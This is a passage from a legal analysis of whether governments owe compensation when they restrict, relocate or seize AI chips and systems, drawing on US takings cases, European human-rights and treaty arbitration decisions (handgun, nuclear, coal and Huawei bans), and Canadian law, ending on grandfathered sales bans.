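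*Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925) went further, because it concerned possession. Georgia made it a crime to have liquor, including liquor that people had bought lawfully for their own use. A sheriff seized Samuels's private stock, and the Court let the state destroy it without paying him. Three years later, in *Miller v. Schoene*, the Court upheld a Virginia law under which officials ordered landowners to cut down their red cedars. The cedars carried a fungus that did them little harm but ruined nearby apple orchards. The owners could keep the timber and recover some of the cost of felling, but got nothing for the standing trees. The Court held that a state forced to choose between two kinds of property may destroy the one it considers less valuable to the public.

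Together these cases would support the uncompensated removal of AI systems that a legislature found dangerous. But all three predate the modern tests, and *Lucas* gave legislatures less freedom. A legislature that makes land worthless cannot avoid paying just by declaring the forbidden use harmful. It has to show that existing nuisance or property law would already have prevented that use. The Court's example was a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The government could order the owner to remove it without compensation, even if nobody knew of the danger when the plant was built.

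A town could use ordinary nuisance law against a data centre whose generators keep the neighbours awake, but it would struggle to use that law against a large training run, because experts dispute the danger and no established line of nuisance cases treats such a run as a public harm. A judge who followed *Mugler* would accept the legislature's finding of danger if it was reasonable, whereas a judge who followed *Lucas* would ask whether somebody could already have sued to stop the activity under existing law. *Lucas* concerned land, so *Mugler* is probably still the better guide for chips and robots, but the Supreme Court has not said so.

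*Per Se Non-Takings* (Davidson and Mulvaney 2025) collects many other situations in which courts refuse compensation outright. In an emergency, for example, officials may destroy a house to stop a fire from spreading, or other property to prevent a flood, without paying the owner. Courts rejected several claims over pandemic closures on similar grounds. The danger usually has to be close. In 1952, the Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies after the retreating American army destroyed their stocks in the Philippines to keep them from the Japanese. Marien points out that the Court did order payment when the government took ships and power plants at home during wartime, far from any fighting. A possible AI disaster forecast for ten years from now is less immediate than a fire or an invasion.

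Law enforcement is another exception. Police in Colorado damaged a house so badly while pursuing an armed suspect that the owners had to rebuild it, and an appeals court rejected their takings claim. A state can also confiscate property that someone used in a crime. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let Michigan keep a car in which a man had sex with a prostitute, even though his wife owned half of it and said she had not known what he was doing. An AI company that broke a valid limit on training could therefore lose its chips without compensation if the statute provided for forfeiture, but other constitutional limits on punishment would still apply.

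The government has an even stronger record in the lower courts when it restricts property for national security. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), a company had spent more than $200 million on a nuclear facility that the Nixon administration had encouraged it to build. Later administrations stopped the project because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. The company received no compensation. The court reasoned that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, provided the restriction is reasonable. This may be the closest precedent for an AI ban, since the government acted on what the technology might lead to rather than on any harm the facility had caused.

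### The bump-stock ban

A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used these devices to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms agency, ATF, decided that they counted as machine guns under existing law. Owners who had bought them lawfully, in some cases after ATF had approved the product, had until March 2019 to destroy them or hand them in, and they received no payment. The ban is a severe test of the Takings Clause because it removed movable devices that private people had bought legally.

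Bump stock owners sued for compensation and lost in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in compensation claims against the federal government, ruled that the owners had never had the right they claimed to have lost. Congress had banned new machine guns for private owners in 1986 and left an agency to apply the ban, so anyone who bought a bump stock after that owned it subject to the risk that the agency would classify it as a machine gun. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a government that bans a dangerous thing ever has to pay for it.

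Maryland passed its own ban on possessing bump stocks and similar devices. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), another appeals court found no taking, partly because, as Marien reports, few kinds of personal property are as heavily regulated as guns and similar devices. The majority also distinguished *Horne*, where the government had claimed the growers' raisins, because Maryland did not require anyone to give a bump stock to the state or a third party. One judge disagreed, reasoning that owners forced to give up possession of something have lost it, whoever ends up with it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

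In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a bump stock does not turn a rifle into a machine gun under the federal statute, so ATF had never had the power to ban it. This removed the premise of *McCutchen*, because the 1986 law had not limited the owners' title, but it did not give the owners compensation. Courts have traditionally held that an official's unauthorised act is not a taking, because the government itself has not acted. But two months after *Cargill*, the Federal Circuit allowed landlords to seek compensation for the federal eviction moratorium during the pandemic, even though the agency that issued it had exceeded its powers. Owners of destroyed bump stocks could now make a similar argument, but the six-year limit on such claims has probably run out for most of them. *Cargill* did not affect Maryland's ban, because it rests on a state statute.

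For AI, the reasons behind these rulings matter more than their results. *McCutchen* would not help a government that passed a new law against chips or robots that no earlier statute had covered. The Maryland reasoning would help somewhat, but household robots have been regulated far less than guns. If AI owners lost a similar case, it would probably be because a court accepted that a ban on possession, unlike a seizure, gives the government nothing.

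### The Supreme Court's turn towards owners

That distinction may not last. Since about 2010, the Supreme Court has moved from weighing circumstances towards fixed rules that automatically require the government to pay. Davidson and Mulvaney trace this shift through *Horne*, *Cedar Point* and *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), which extended scrutiny of building-permit conditions to those that legislatures impose. The change favours owners, because governments win far less often under such rules than under *Penn Central*. They also consider it plausible that the Court will abandon *Penn Central*.

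Froomkin (2025), in *Taking Stock of Property Essentialism*, thinks the change affects more than how much governments must pay. The Court required payment in *Cedar Point* although the growers could show no economic loss, so market value could not measure the wrong. In his view, the Court was protecting the owner's authority over the land, which is the purpose of a property rule. If later courts fully applied this reasoning, they would try to deter governments from interfering with property instead of making them pay for it, and owners would come closer to holding a veto. But Froomkin calls the stronger language "little more than rhetorical" so far and urges the Court to keep *Cedar Point* narrow. He also warns that heavier duties on regulators could push governments to own more things directly.

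Davidson and Mulvaney contrast this trend with the long list of fixed rules under which governments owe nothing. Besides fires, crimes and nuisances, the list includes taxation, the public's ancient rights over navigable water, and cases in which American law stopped treating something as property at all. The clearest such case is the abolition of slavery, where the Fourteenth Amendment expressly ruled out paying former slaveholders. Davidson and Mulvaney conclude that a Court that prefers fixed rules need not always side with owners.

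They show that the government has many arguments, but not that the current Supreme Court will accept them. Many of their examples come from lower courts, and the reasoning in the police and security cases is often thin. The arguments they list also have limits. The federal government normally pays nothing when it improves navigation, yet in *Kaiser Aetna v. United States* (1979) it had to pay before it could open a private marina to the public, because officials had led the developer to expect that the marina would stay private. An AI company might argue the same about a data centre it built with the government's encouragement, though *Allied-General* gives reason to doubt that it would win.

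### Trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit

Companies that make AI models can also seek compensation over information, rather than hardware. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that pesticide makers had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency before they could sell a product. The agency wanted to use Monsanto's data to approve rival products. The Supreme Court held that this use took Monsanto's property if the company had submitted the data while a statute promised secrecy. A company that submitted data knowing the agency might use or publish it had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and therefore no claim.

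In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law as an uncompensated taking. The law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. As Musser explains, one thought that publication destroyed the whole value of a secret and so required payment under *Lucas*, while the other would have limited *Lucas* to land and relied on *Penn Central*. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets.

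The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, has been less receptive to such claims. An Oregon law makes drug companies report pricing information and lets the state publish their trade secrets if publication is in the public interest. A trial judge found a taking, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), finding that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported the companies. The court was considering the law on its face, before Oregon had published any secrets, and a company whose secret the state had published might do better. The industry's trade group, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it would leave drug companies unable to bring any takings claim over their secrets.

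xAI challenged California's AB 2013, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets without payment. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources, its owners, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. It does not require them to publish model weights or the datasets themselves.

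In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had not shown what was special about its own data, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. The judge also noted, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, that xAI could sue for compensation later if the law did take something. xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical at the hearing on 18 November and mentioned the drug-pricing decision. By 28 November they had not published a ruling, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

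AB 2013 requires so little disclosure that xAI's difficulties are weak evidence about stricter laws. Musser expects AI companies to bring more such claims, because they rely so heavily on trade secrecy and rivals can learn a lot from small disclosures. A law that forced a company to publish its weights would be the clearest case for such a claim. If a law instead required the company to give the weights to an agency in confidence, they would remain secret. *Monsanto* shows that there would be limits on what the agency could do with its copy.

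Drawing on the two older cases, Musser advises legislators not to promise secrecy if they may later need to publish what companies submit, although some scholars think that a government cannot make companies give up their secrets as a condition of a licence. Musser also advises legislators to give companies a way to claim compensation. Massachusetts provided none, and its whole law was struck down, whereas the pesticide statute sent disputes over payment to arbitration, and the Supreme Court left the statute in force.

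### The argument that banning a foreign app needs no payment

In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business or see it banned. One of TikTok's objections was that this was a taking. Marien argues that the government would owe no payment to TikTok or to other foreign web services. He assumes that the company has some property at stake, such as contracts and data, but says the automatic duty to pay under *Lucas* doesn't apply because it covers only land, which leaves the *Penn Central* test.

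Marien would have courts decide what an owner could reasonably expect by asking whether the government has pursued the same aim before and whether this particular business should have foreseen the particular method. He uses the second question to reconcile cases that seem to conflict. Gambling and tobacco were both heavily regulated, but South Carolina banned poker machines in a familiar way, while nobody had previously made cigarette companies publish their recipes. A forced sale for national security reasons resembles an import ban, which governments have long used, so a foreign company should expect that one is possible. In one of the cases he relies on, American engineers lost their contracts in Libya because of sanctions, and the court refused compensation partly because worsening relations between the two countries were common knowledge.

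Under this approach, past regulation lowers what owners may expect, so a government that regulates a great deal owes less each time, however much the owners lose. Marien accepts this drawback because he thinks it would be worse to let a complete loss of value outweigh everything else. Governments might then have to pay for many ordinary product bans.

The courts decided TikTok's case on narrower grounds. In December 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the takings claim because ByteDance could still sell the business and so had not lost everything. The Supreme Court upheld the law a month later but considered only freedom of speech. Marien's argument still helps to defend a ban on a chatbot run from a rival country, but it would be less help in defending a ban on American models or on chips inside the United States. The government has restricted exports of advanced chips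 for several years, so owners should expect limits on selling them to China, but those restrictions gave little warning that owners might lose the right to run the chips at home.

### Three measures against one owner of AI chips

Suppose a company bought 10,000 AI chips for $300 million, keeps them in a rented building, and uses them to train models and answer customers' questions. Congress then passes one of three laws. Under the first, nobody may use such chips for a training run above a certain size. Under the second, the company must move the chips to an inspected site. Under the third, the government seizes them.

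| Question | Limit on use | Compulsory relocation | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it property? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has the government acquired it? | No | No, if the company chooses a private site and controls access; *uncertain* if officials control the chips | Yes |
| Has all value gone? | No, the chips can still answer questions | No | Irrelevant |
| How do the *Penn Central* factors fall? | Probably for the government | Probably for the government, unless the move costs nearly as much as the chips are worth | Irrelevant |
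| Does an exception apply? | Possibly, but the government probably doesn't need one | Possibly, but the government may not need one | Only in an emergency or after a crime; *uncertain* if a ban makes the chips contraband |
| Must the government pay? | Probably not | *Uncertain* | Yes, as a rule |

The limit on use is the safest of the three for the government. Even if it cut the value of the chips to $100 million, the company would have lost a smaller share of its property's value than Mugler did. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a rule that stopped the company from using the chips for anything. *Lucas* suggests that owners of personal property bear the risk of such a rule, but the Court's remark applies most clearly to goods that earn money only by being sold, and chips earn money through use.

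The Lake Tahoe landowners' property could recover its value after the temporary 32-month halt. If chips stay competitive for five years, a halt of the same length would use up more than half of that time. A court that considered the property's whole life, as *Tahoe-Sierra* requires, could therefore find a much heavier loss for chips than for land. No Supreme Court decision settles how to treat property that loses its value this quickly.

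Compulsory relocation is the most uncertain of the three. If the company could pick any approved private site, pay for the move and keep control of its chips, the law would resemble zoning. If it had to hand the chips to a government facility and ask permission to use them, it could compare itself to the raisin growers, who won although they had kept a claim to part of the proceeds. Inspections fall between these cases. *Cedar Point* left room for inspections that are a reasonable condition of a licence, so a licensing system would be legally safer than simply giving officials a right to enter. If officials permanently attached a government device to the company's servers, the company could rely on *Loretto*, where the cable company owned the boxes on the landlord's building. It would have a weaker case if the law required it to buy and install the device itself, much as building codes require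 landlords to fit smoke detectors. A landlord whose building the chips left would lose a tenant, but courts rarely treat that as a taking while the building has other uses.

Under *Horne*, the government must pay market value for chips it seizes. It could try to avoid paying by banning possession and ordering owners to destroy their chips, as Georgia did with liquor and ATF did with bump stocks. That would be hard to defend if officials then ran the chips themselves, since the government would be acquiring something useful. If the government did want the chips destroyed, *Samuels* and the Maryland decision would support it. But the dissenting judge in the Maryland case would have let the owners' claim go ahead, and since *Horne* the Supreme Court has not decided whether a government must pay owners when it bans possession of things they bought lawfully.

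## Property protection in Europe, Canada and investment treaties

In American law, the owner of an AI chip has the strongest claim to compensation if the government has acquired the chip. European courts also distinguish taking property from restricting its use, but the distinction matters less. A European state may owe compensation for a restriction that places too great a burden on one owner, and it is sometimes allowed to pay less than market value for property it seizes. Canada's constitution does not protect property. In any of these places, a foreign owner may also have a treaty claim that local competitors lack.

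### Deprivation and control of use

A court in Strasbourg enforces the European Convention on Human Rights against 46 states. The Convention's original text left out property, but nearly all of those states have since ratified Protocol 1. Article 1 of that protocol entitles every "natural or legal person" to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. Companies are legal persons, so an AI developer can rely on the article too.

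Possessions include more than physical things. UK Human Rights Blog's *Protocol 1 Article 1* lists company shares, patents, business goodwill and a licence to serve alcohol. A patent holder may therefore be better protected in Europe than in the United States. A company could also argue that a licence to run a large model is a possession.

Besides the general guarantee, the article has two specific rules. The first covers *deprivation*, where the owner loses the property. The state may do this only in the public interest and under conditions set by law. The second covers *control of use*, where the owner keeps the property but must obey rules that the state considers necessary in the general interest.

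Whether an owner is entitled to payment depends partly on whether the state deprives them of property or only controls its use. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the Court considered a law that let long-term tenants buy their homes from the landlord. It said that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value would normally be disproportionate, though the public interest could justify paying less than the full market price. When the state only controls how property is used, the owner normally has no right to payment.

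In either case the Court applies a *fair-balance* test. The measure must have a legal basis and a public purpose, and its burden must be proportionate to that purpose. The state fails the test if one owner bears "an individual and excessive burden". Compensation can keep a burden from being excessive, as can advance notice or other uses for the property.

A cap on the size of training runs would be a control of use, since the company could still do other work with its chips. A permanent ban on switching on a certain type of robot is harder to classify. The Court can find a deprivation in fact if property has become wholly unusable, even though the owner still has title.

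### Britain's handgun ban

In March 1996 a man shot dead sixteen children and a teacher at a primary school in Scotland. The next year, Parliament banned private possession of handguns and set up schemes to pay owners and dealers for the guns they surrendered. Several dealers then complained under the European Convention on Human Rights because the schemes paid nothing for the damage to their businesses.

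The applicant in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. the United Kingdom* (2000) was a wholesaler that had made 30 per cent of its sales from handguns and related products. It received £890,000 for its stock, based on what it had paid for the guns plus 25 per cent. The European Court of Human Rights rejected its complaint without a full hearing on the merits. The Court would not consider the lost profits, because future income is not a possession until someone has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. Goodwill could be a possession, but the Court treated any harm to it as the result of a control of the use of property.

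The Court then found that the burden was not excessive. Britain had controlled firearms since 1920 and tightened the controls several times, so a gun dealer could not expect to keep selling any particular type of weapon. Most of the company's trade was in other goods. It still owned its offices and warehouse and could use them for something else. The extra 25 per cent also covered some of the profit or goodwill it had lost.

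The second decision, *Findlater v. the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 2000), gave legislatures even more freedom. Gordon Findlater sold handguns in Glasgow and had paid £2,600 for the goodwill of the business. The Court noted that a safety ban always hurts many businesses to different degrees. It held that national authorities have wide discretion to decide which kinds of loss to compensate, and that it would respect their choice unless that choice was "manifestly arbitrary or unreasonable". The Court accepted Parliament's decision to pay for the guns and nothing else.

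The European Court of Human Rights also rejected complaints from some businesses that had suffered far more than the wholesaler. In *C.E.M. Firearms Limited and Bradford Shooting Centre and 11 Others* (2000), one applicant reported that its turnover had fallen by more than 90 per cent, and a shooting club shrank from over 1,000 members to fewer than 40.

The British government's defence in *Findlater* included a speech to Parliament by Jack Straw, then the opposition's spokesman on home affairs. Straw said he would have liked to compensate everybody, but he feared the precedent because the "enormous cost involved" could prevent later governments from making safety rules for furniture, medicines or transport. The government of the day agreed. Both main parties therefore saw full compensation as a possible barrier to regulation and avoided it by paying only for the guns.

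A European state that banned a type of household robot could probably follow the same plan, paying for the robots but not for the business losses of repair shops, software firms and dealers. The decisions give weaker support for paying nothing at all, because all the dealers had received money for their guns and the Court never had to decide whether Britain could have taken them for free. Robot makers also have not faced a history of tightening controls comparable to the one that counted against the gun trade.

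### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany shut down its nuclear power industry, which it had once encouraged. The plants' owners sued for ten years and won substantial compensation, but their lawsuits did not keep any reactors running.

The first law came in 2002, after the government had negotiated terms with the power companies. It banned new nuclear plants and gave each existing plant a quota of electricity it could still produce, based on an operating life of about 32 years. Companies could transfer unused quota between plants. The law set no closing dates, so a plant that ran less than expected could stay open longer.

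In 2010 a new government kept the goal of ending nuclear power but added quotas that extended the plants' lives by an average of twelve years. In March 2011, three months after the extension took effect, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. The German government had the oldest reactors switched off within days. That summer the legislature passed a law that cancelled the extra quotas, set a final closing date for every plant, and provided no compensation. Eight of the country's seventeen reactors closed at once, and the other nine were to close in stages by the end of 2022.

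The haste led to one legal defeat. A court in the state of Hesse later found that the order to stop RWE's Biblis plant for three months was unlawful, partly because officials had not given the company a hearing first. By then the new law had closed Biblis permanently, so RWE could seek damages but could not restart the plant.

E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Under German law, a measure is an *expropriation* only if the state takes property for itself or for somebody else, and then the statute must provide for compensation. In December 2016, the Court held that the nuclear phase-out was not an expropriation, because the law only redefined what the owners could do with their property and nobody had acquired the reactors or the quotas.

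American courts would often stop there. The German judges went on to ask whether the new limits treated the owners fairly, and they divided the losses into three groups:

- The extra quotas of 2010 needed no compensation. The companies had not earned them, since they came from a political decision that a later legislature could reverse.
- Some of the 2002 quotas did need protection. RWE and Vattenfall could not use up theirs before the new closing dates, while their competitors could. The legislature had promised these quotas as part of the original bargain.
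- Companies could also claim for investments that they had made between October 2010 and March 2011 in reliance on the longer operating lives, and that the reversal had made worthless.

The Court gave the legislature until June 2018 to correct the law but let the closures go ahead. It accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors, but held that the legislature could still reconsider a high-risk technology and take public acceptance into account. That reasoning would help a government that wanted to end an AI activity because of disputed risks.

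Vattenfall had meanwhile opened a second case in 2012, claiming about €4.7 billion from Germany before an international tribunal under a treaty that protects energy investors. RWE, a German company, could not bring such a claim against its own government.

The legislature first tried to correct this with a law that required the companies to try to sell their unused quotas before they could claim compensation. The Constitutional Court found in 2020 that the law had never properly taken effect and would have been inadequate even if it had. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion, and they dropped all their claims.

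| Company | Payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | 2002 quotas that it could not use |
| RWE | €880 million | 2002 quotas that it could not use, and some wasted investments |
| EnBW | €80 million | Investments that relied on the 2010 law |
| E.ON | €42.5 million | Investments that relied on the 2010 law |

The treaty claim may have made Germany more willing to settle, but it doesn't appear to have secured Vattenfall a better rate. The settlement used the same price, €33.22 per megawatt-hour, for both companies' unused quotas. Vattenfall received the most because it had more unused quota. The government let the last three reactors run past the deadline, until April 2023, because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

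For AI, the danger is mostly that governments will make promises and then withdraw them. Suppose a government gives every large data centre a fixed allowance of training computation, and companies buy chips in reliance on it. If the government then closed the data centres before they could use the allowance, the companies would have an argument like RWE's. That argument would be much weaker if their licences expressly allowed the government to shorten them for safety reasons.

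### The Dutch coal ban

The Netherlands passed a law in 2019 that bans burning coal to generate electricity. It gave the newest plants until 2030 to stop or switch to another fuel. RWE and Uniper had opened large coal plants there a few years earlier, and they wanted compensation for the years of operation they would lose.

The District Court of The Hague rejected the companies' claims in November 2022. It accepted that the law seriously interfered with their property, but classified it as a control of use under Article 1 of Protocol 1. The companies had known when they invested that governments would have to cut carbon emissions. They also had about ten years to earn money from the plants or convert them to another fuel. The court found that this transition period was enough to strike a fair balance.

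An older plant in Amsterdam had to stop burning coal by the end of 2019, with almost no transition period, and the Dutch state paid its owner, Vattenfall, €52.5 million. The difference fits the court's reasoning, since an owner given more time needs less compensation. Politics also affects the amount paid. Germany promised its brown-coal operators €4.35 billion for the country's coal exit, though the Dutch decision suggests that a law giving enough notice need not cost so much.

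A coal plant can run for forty years, but a chip may be competitive for only about five, so a ban announced five years ahead would let owners get most of the value from the chips they had already bought. That much notice would be useless against a danger that a government expected the following year.

RWE and Uniper also began treaty claims against the Netherlands, and RWE asked for about €1.4 billion. Neither company got a ruling on compensation. Uniper gave up its case as a condition of a rescue by the German government, and RWE withdrew after Germany's highest civil court ruled that such claims within the EU were inadmissible.

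### How a foreign owner can sue outside the national courts

A *bilateral investment treaty* is an agreement in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. The states typically promise to compensate investors for expropriation and to treat them fairly and without discrimination. As The Legal 500's *Sweden's Supreme Court On MFN Clauses* (2026) explains, many of these treaties also contain a standing offer to arbitrate. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim, and a panel of arbitrators then decides whether the state broke the treaty. Some investment treaties, including the one Vattenfall used, cover many states.

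Arbitrators usually award money and leave the state's law in force, so a treaty works like a liability rule. But the award can be hard to avoid. Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body whose awards other member states must recognise. In March 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that Spain and Zimbabwe could not use state immunity to stop investors from registering awards of €101 million and $125 million in England, as Mondaq's *State Immunity And ICSID Awards* reports. Registration does not guarantee payment, because a state can still claim immunity when an investor tries to seize its assets.

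The clearest sign that a treaty claim can delay a restriction comes from tobacco. Philip Morris used a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia to challenge Australia's law requiring plain cigarette packets. New Zealand wanted a similar law, but in 2013 its government said it would wait to see how the legal challenges turned out. The tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim in 2015 because the company had moved its investment to Hong Kong to sue. New Zealand passed its law the following year. Although the claim failed, it probably helped to delay New Zealand's law by several years.

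Access to arbitration under these treaties depends on the investor's nationality. European Union law no longer allows investors from one member state to use them to arbitrate against another. The result can look arbitrary. In one Swedish case, four investors from EU countries and one from Switzerland had jointly brought an arbitration against Poland, claiming that its actions had made their investments worthless. The Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* records that the award stayed valid between Poland and the Swiss investor, although a lower court had declared all of it invalid because the arbitration clause conflicted with EU law. A Dutch ban on AI data centres could therefore expose the Netherlands to claims from Swiss or Asian owners, while a German owner would have to use the ordinary courts.

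### Huawei v. Sweden

The closest treaty case to a ban on AI hardware concerns mobile networks. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator, on the advice of the intelligence services, barred the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE from the country's new 5G networks. Operators had until 1 January 2025 to remove equipment they had already installed, according to Tech Observer's *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to court over 5G ban*. Huawei challenged the ban in the Swedish courts and lost in June 2021, according to The Star's *Huawei 5G ban is upheld by Swedish court* (2021).

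Huawei then brought a claim at ICSID in January 2022 under the treaty between China and Sweden, arguing that the exclusion was discriminatory and damaged its investment in Sweden. Sweden answers that Huawei never had a protected or authorised investment in 5G, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023). Sweden asked the tribunal to decide its preliminary objections first, which could have ended the case early. The arbitrators refused because the objections were too closely tied to the rest of the dispute, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's 5G Ban Claim* (2023). In June 2024 they found that the European Commission had a significant interest in the case, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024).

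The main hearing ran from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024), issued six days later, dealt with the remaining steps. No award is publicly known to have followed. The claim did not stop the ban, which applied throughout the arbitration.

Even a victory for Huawei would do little to establish a data-centre company's rights over its own chips, because Huawei sold the equipment and the Swedish operators owned it. Huawei's position resembles that of a foreign chip maker shut out of a market. The chip maker must first show that it has an investment in the country, such as a subsidiary or contracts; hoping for future sales is not enough. Sweden can also argue that states decide for themselves how to protect national security, though tribunals in other cases have not always accepted a government's judgment on that.

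### When the owner of the equipment sues

The telecoms operators' own cases are closer to the situation of an AI data centre's owner. TDC NET, Denmark's largest operator of digital infrastructure, had built part of its fibre network with Huawei equipment since 2011. A law that took effect in 2021 let the authorities ban equipment on security grounds, and in 2023 they ordered TDC NET to remove the Huawei equipment from that part of the network. On 24 June 2026 a Danish appeal court ruled that the order was an expropriation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). The Danish Constitution entitled the company to full compensation. TDC NET had asked for 195 million kroner, and the court awarded 80 million, about $12 million.

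The court reasoned that the company had built the network in good faith over many years and that the order in practice forced it to replace everything. The authorities had also directed the order at TDC NET specifically, and the court found that it "went beyond ordinary regulation". A law that applied the same limit to every owner of AI chips would avoid the objection that it singled out one company. It would also have to leave the owners more than TDC NET had left, or give them time to adapt.

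An Estonian case supports the opposite conclusion. In 2022 the operator Elisa Eesti asked for permission to keep using Huawei equipment in its older networks and to install more for 5G, according to FRA's *Estonia / Tallinn Administrative Court / Case No. 3-22-2556, CJEU Case C-354/24*. The authorities refused, Elisa sued, and the Estonian court sent questions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. An Advocate General, a member of that court who proposes an answer to the judges, gave her opinion in March 2026. According to the court's summary, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), she considers that a security ban on equipment limits its use but does not deprive the owner of it. In her view, the company would normally receive no compensation unless a national court found the burden disproportionately heavy.

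Her opinion also limits how governments may choose their targets. The authorities must assess the particular equipment and how the operator would use it, rather than rely on general suspicion of the manufacturer. If a state banned all AI chips from one country without such an assessment, a court could annul the ban even if the state owed no compensation. That would be a real obstacle, but the state could remove it by doing the assessment.

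The Danish ruling and the Estonian opinion can both stand, because EU law sets a minimum and a national constitution may give owners more protection. TDC NET's replacement of its whole network might also count as a disproportionately heavy burden under the Advocate General's own test. The opinion does not bind the judges. Their decision was expected before the end of 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU court to clarify EU boundaries on national security measures*. A Romanian court has paused Huawei's lawsuit to wait for that decision, according to Moise's *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat* (2026).

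The answer could shift a large cost from operators to taxpayers. Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions* describes a law the EU is considering that would let the Commission exclude suppliers it considers high-risk from critical networks. The telecoms industry estimates that removing Huawei and ZTE across the EU would cost €40 billion, a figure the Commission disputes (Udinmwen, 2026, *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more*). Some governments might well vote against removal if most of that cost fell on national budgets, while operators would have more reason to lobby if they had to bear it.

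### Canada's common-law protection

The Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which Canada added to its constitution in 1982, does not include property rights. An older federal statute, the Canadian Bill of Rights, does mention property, but in *Authorson v. Canada* (2003) the Supreme Court held that the statute doesn't prevent Parliament from taking property without payment if Parliament says so clearly.

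Owners can still rely on judge-made common law. Judges presume that a legislature means to pay for what it takes unless the statute clearly provides otherwise. In *Manitoba Fisheries v. The Queen* (1978), a federal law gave a state corporation a monopoly on exports of freshwater fish, which put a private exporter out of business. The law had no provision on compensation. The Supreme Court ordered the government to pay for the company's goodwill because the state corporation had gained its customers. If Parliament gave a public laboratory the exclusive right to train large AI models, a private developer could make the same argument. The British gun dealers could not have made it, because nobody took over their handgun trade.

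In Canadian law, a regulation can also amount to a *constructive taking*, even though the owner keeps the title. In *Annapolis Group Inc. v. Halifax Regional Municipality* (2022), a developer owned a large area of undeveloped land outside Halifax. The city refused to let it build there, and the company alleged that the city was encouraging people to use the land as a public park. Lower-court judges had dismissed the constructive taking claim before trial.

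The Supreme Court of Canada revived the claim against Halifax by five votes to four, sending it to trial without deciding whether Halifax owed anything. To succeed, an owner must prove that the public authority acquired a beneficial interest in the property and that the owner lost all reasonable uses of it. The majority held that a beneficial interest can be any advantage the authority gains from the property, such as getting a park without buying the land. The authority's purpose can help prove this. The four dissenting judges would have required something closer to an actual property right, and warned that the wider test could make cities liable for ordinary zoning.

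An order to switch off AI chips would remove their reasonable uses, but the owner would struggle to show that the government had gained an advantage from idle hardware. The owner could argue that public safety is an advantage, though this would stretch even the majority's test. The claim would be much stronger if officials used the chips themselves. In either case, Parliament could avoid the common-law duty to compensate by stating in the statute that it would pay nothing.

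A statute that expressly refuses compensation would not end a claim under an investment treaty. American companies lost the right to bring new investment claims against Canada in 2023, under the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA, but Japanese companies can still bring them under a Pacific trade agreement. If Canada's Parliament closed private AI data centres and expressly refused compensation, a Japanese owner might therefore recover damages, while Canadian and American owners would have to bear their own losses.

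## Bans on new sales that leave existing owners alone

A legislature can restrict a technology without paying owners or searching their homes if it bans new sales and lets people keep what they already have. Lawyers call this exemption for existing owners *grandfathering*. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, finds it in American rules on pollution, land use, building safety, professional licences and guns.

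Legislators have practical reasons to choose this kind of ban. Existing owners keep what they have, so the government rarely owes compensation and police don't have to search homes for banned items. These owners might otherwise lead the opposition, but they have little reason to object, and some gain because the ban makes their property scarcer. Manufacturers still lose future sales and may fight the ban, but they are far fewer than the owners.

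A ban on new sales leaves the old stock in use, where it goes on causing the harm that prompted the ban. People who hear of the ban in advance can also buy before it starts. When Canada's government announced a freeze on handgun sales in May 2022, customers rushed to gun shops. The government blocked most commercial imports of handguns in August because the freeze would not begin until October.

### When an exemption is worth its cost

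Shavell argues that a rule can be right for newcomers and wrong for people who complied with an older rule. Newcomers have to spend money on a safety device anyway, so they should buy the best one. Existing owners would have to pay for a second device, and society would gain only the added safety of the second device over the first.

In his example, a firm has a device that cuts the chance of an accident to 7 per cent. The firm and the regulator then learn how much an accident would cost, and the regulator has to decide whether to make the firm buy a better device.

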